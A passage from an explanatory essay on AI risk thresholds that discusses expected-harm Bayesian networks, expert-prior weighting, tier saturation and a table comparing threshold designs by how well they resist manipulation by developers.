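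The inputs are the main weakness, as Jackson and colleagues largely acknowledge. Data on AI-enabled attacks are often unavailable, and experts disagree about how severe the threats are. Security companies' reports are an important source of baseline figures, but the companies may exaggerate threats such as phishing to increase demand for their products. The researchers suggest combining varied sources, which helps only if the sources aren't all biased in the same direction.

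Expert opinion can also outweigh real observations. In the proposed method, analysts treat an expert's estimate as if it came from a number of past cases, with more cases for a more confident expert. Suppose an expert puts the success rate of an attack at 10%, and investigators then observe six successes in 20 attempts. The combined rate is 13% if the expert's estimate counts as 100 cases, and 23% if it counts as ten. A developer that wanted the lower figure could get it by counting the estimate as more cases.

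Checking the finished network is difficult too, because no dataset records which risks turned out to be intolerable. Jackson and colleagues suggest several partial checks, such as whether its results match experts' attack tests and whether it would have predicted later incidents. Someone must also keep revising the network's structure as attackers change their methods, much as EPSS needs retraining. Even an accurate probability does not determine how much risk is acceptable, which Jackson and colleagues describe as a question for society.

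They suggest that the final node might have states such as Low, Medium, High and Intolerable. Saturation could also return if a company published only the most likely state, because several models could then share "Intolerable" just as OpenAI's models share Critical. To avoid this, the company would have to publish the probability of each state as well.

### How the repairs compare

| Repair | Preserves order | Keeps an absolute limit | Fits capacity | Resists manipulation |
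|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relative threshold | Only separates items near the frontier from the rest | No | Roughly, while the frontier keeps moving | Partly, since auditors can check compute, but one large run moves the threshold |
| Higher tier | Only between tiers | Yes, if the old duties stay | Until models fill the new tier | Weakly, if the company writes and judges its own tiers |
| Marginal risk | Ranks what each item adds, not its total danger | Only with a fixed baseline | Not by design | Weakly, because the baseline can decide the result |
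| Expected harm | Yes, if the estimates are good enough | Yes, if someone sets a limit | Only by sorting the list | Weakly, unless outsiders can examine the inputs |

A regulator can use one rule to set an absolute limit and another to keep its workload manageable, since no single threshold can guarantee both. For example, the AI Office could keep basic duties for every model above a fixed threshold and send its testers first to the 15 models with the highest expected harm. Kumar and Manning suggest something similar, with lighter requirements for less risky models and more staff to handle the growing number.

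Manipulation is harder to prevent by redesigning the score, because every version in the table depends on a choice that a developer could make in its own favour. Training compute leaves the least room for judgement but is the least informative about danger, while expected harm is the most informative but requires the most assumptions. A developer could still supply the evidence for an expected-harm score, but somebody with no stake in the release should choose the baseline, the weight given to experts and the acceptable level of risk before the results arrive.
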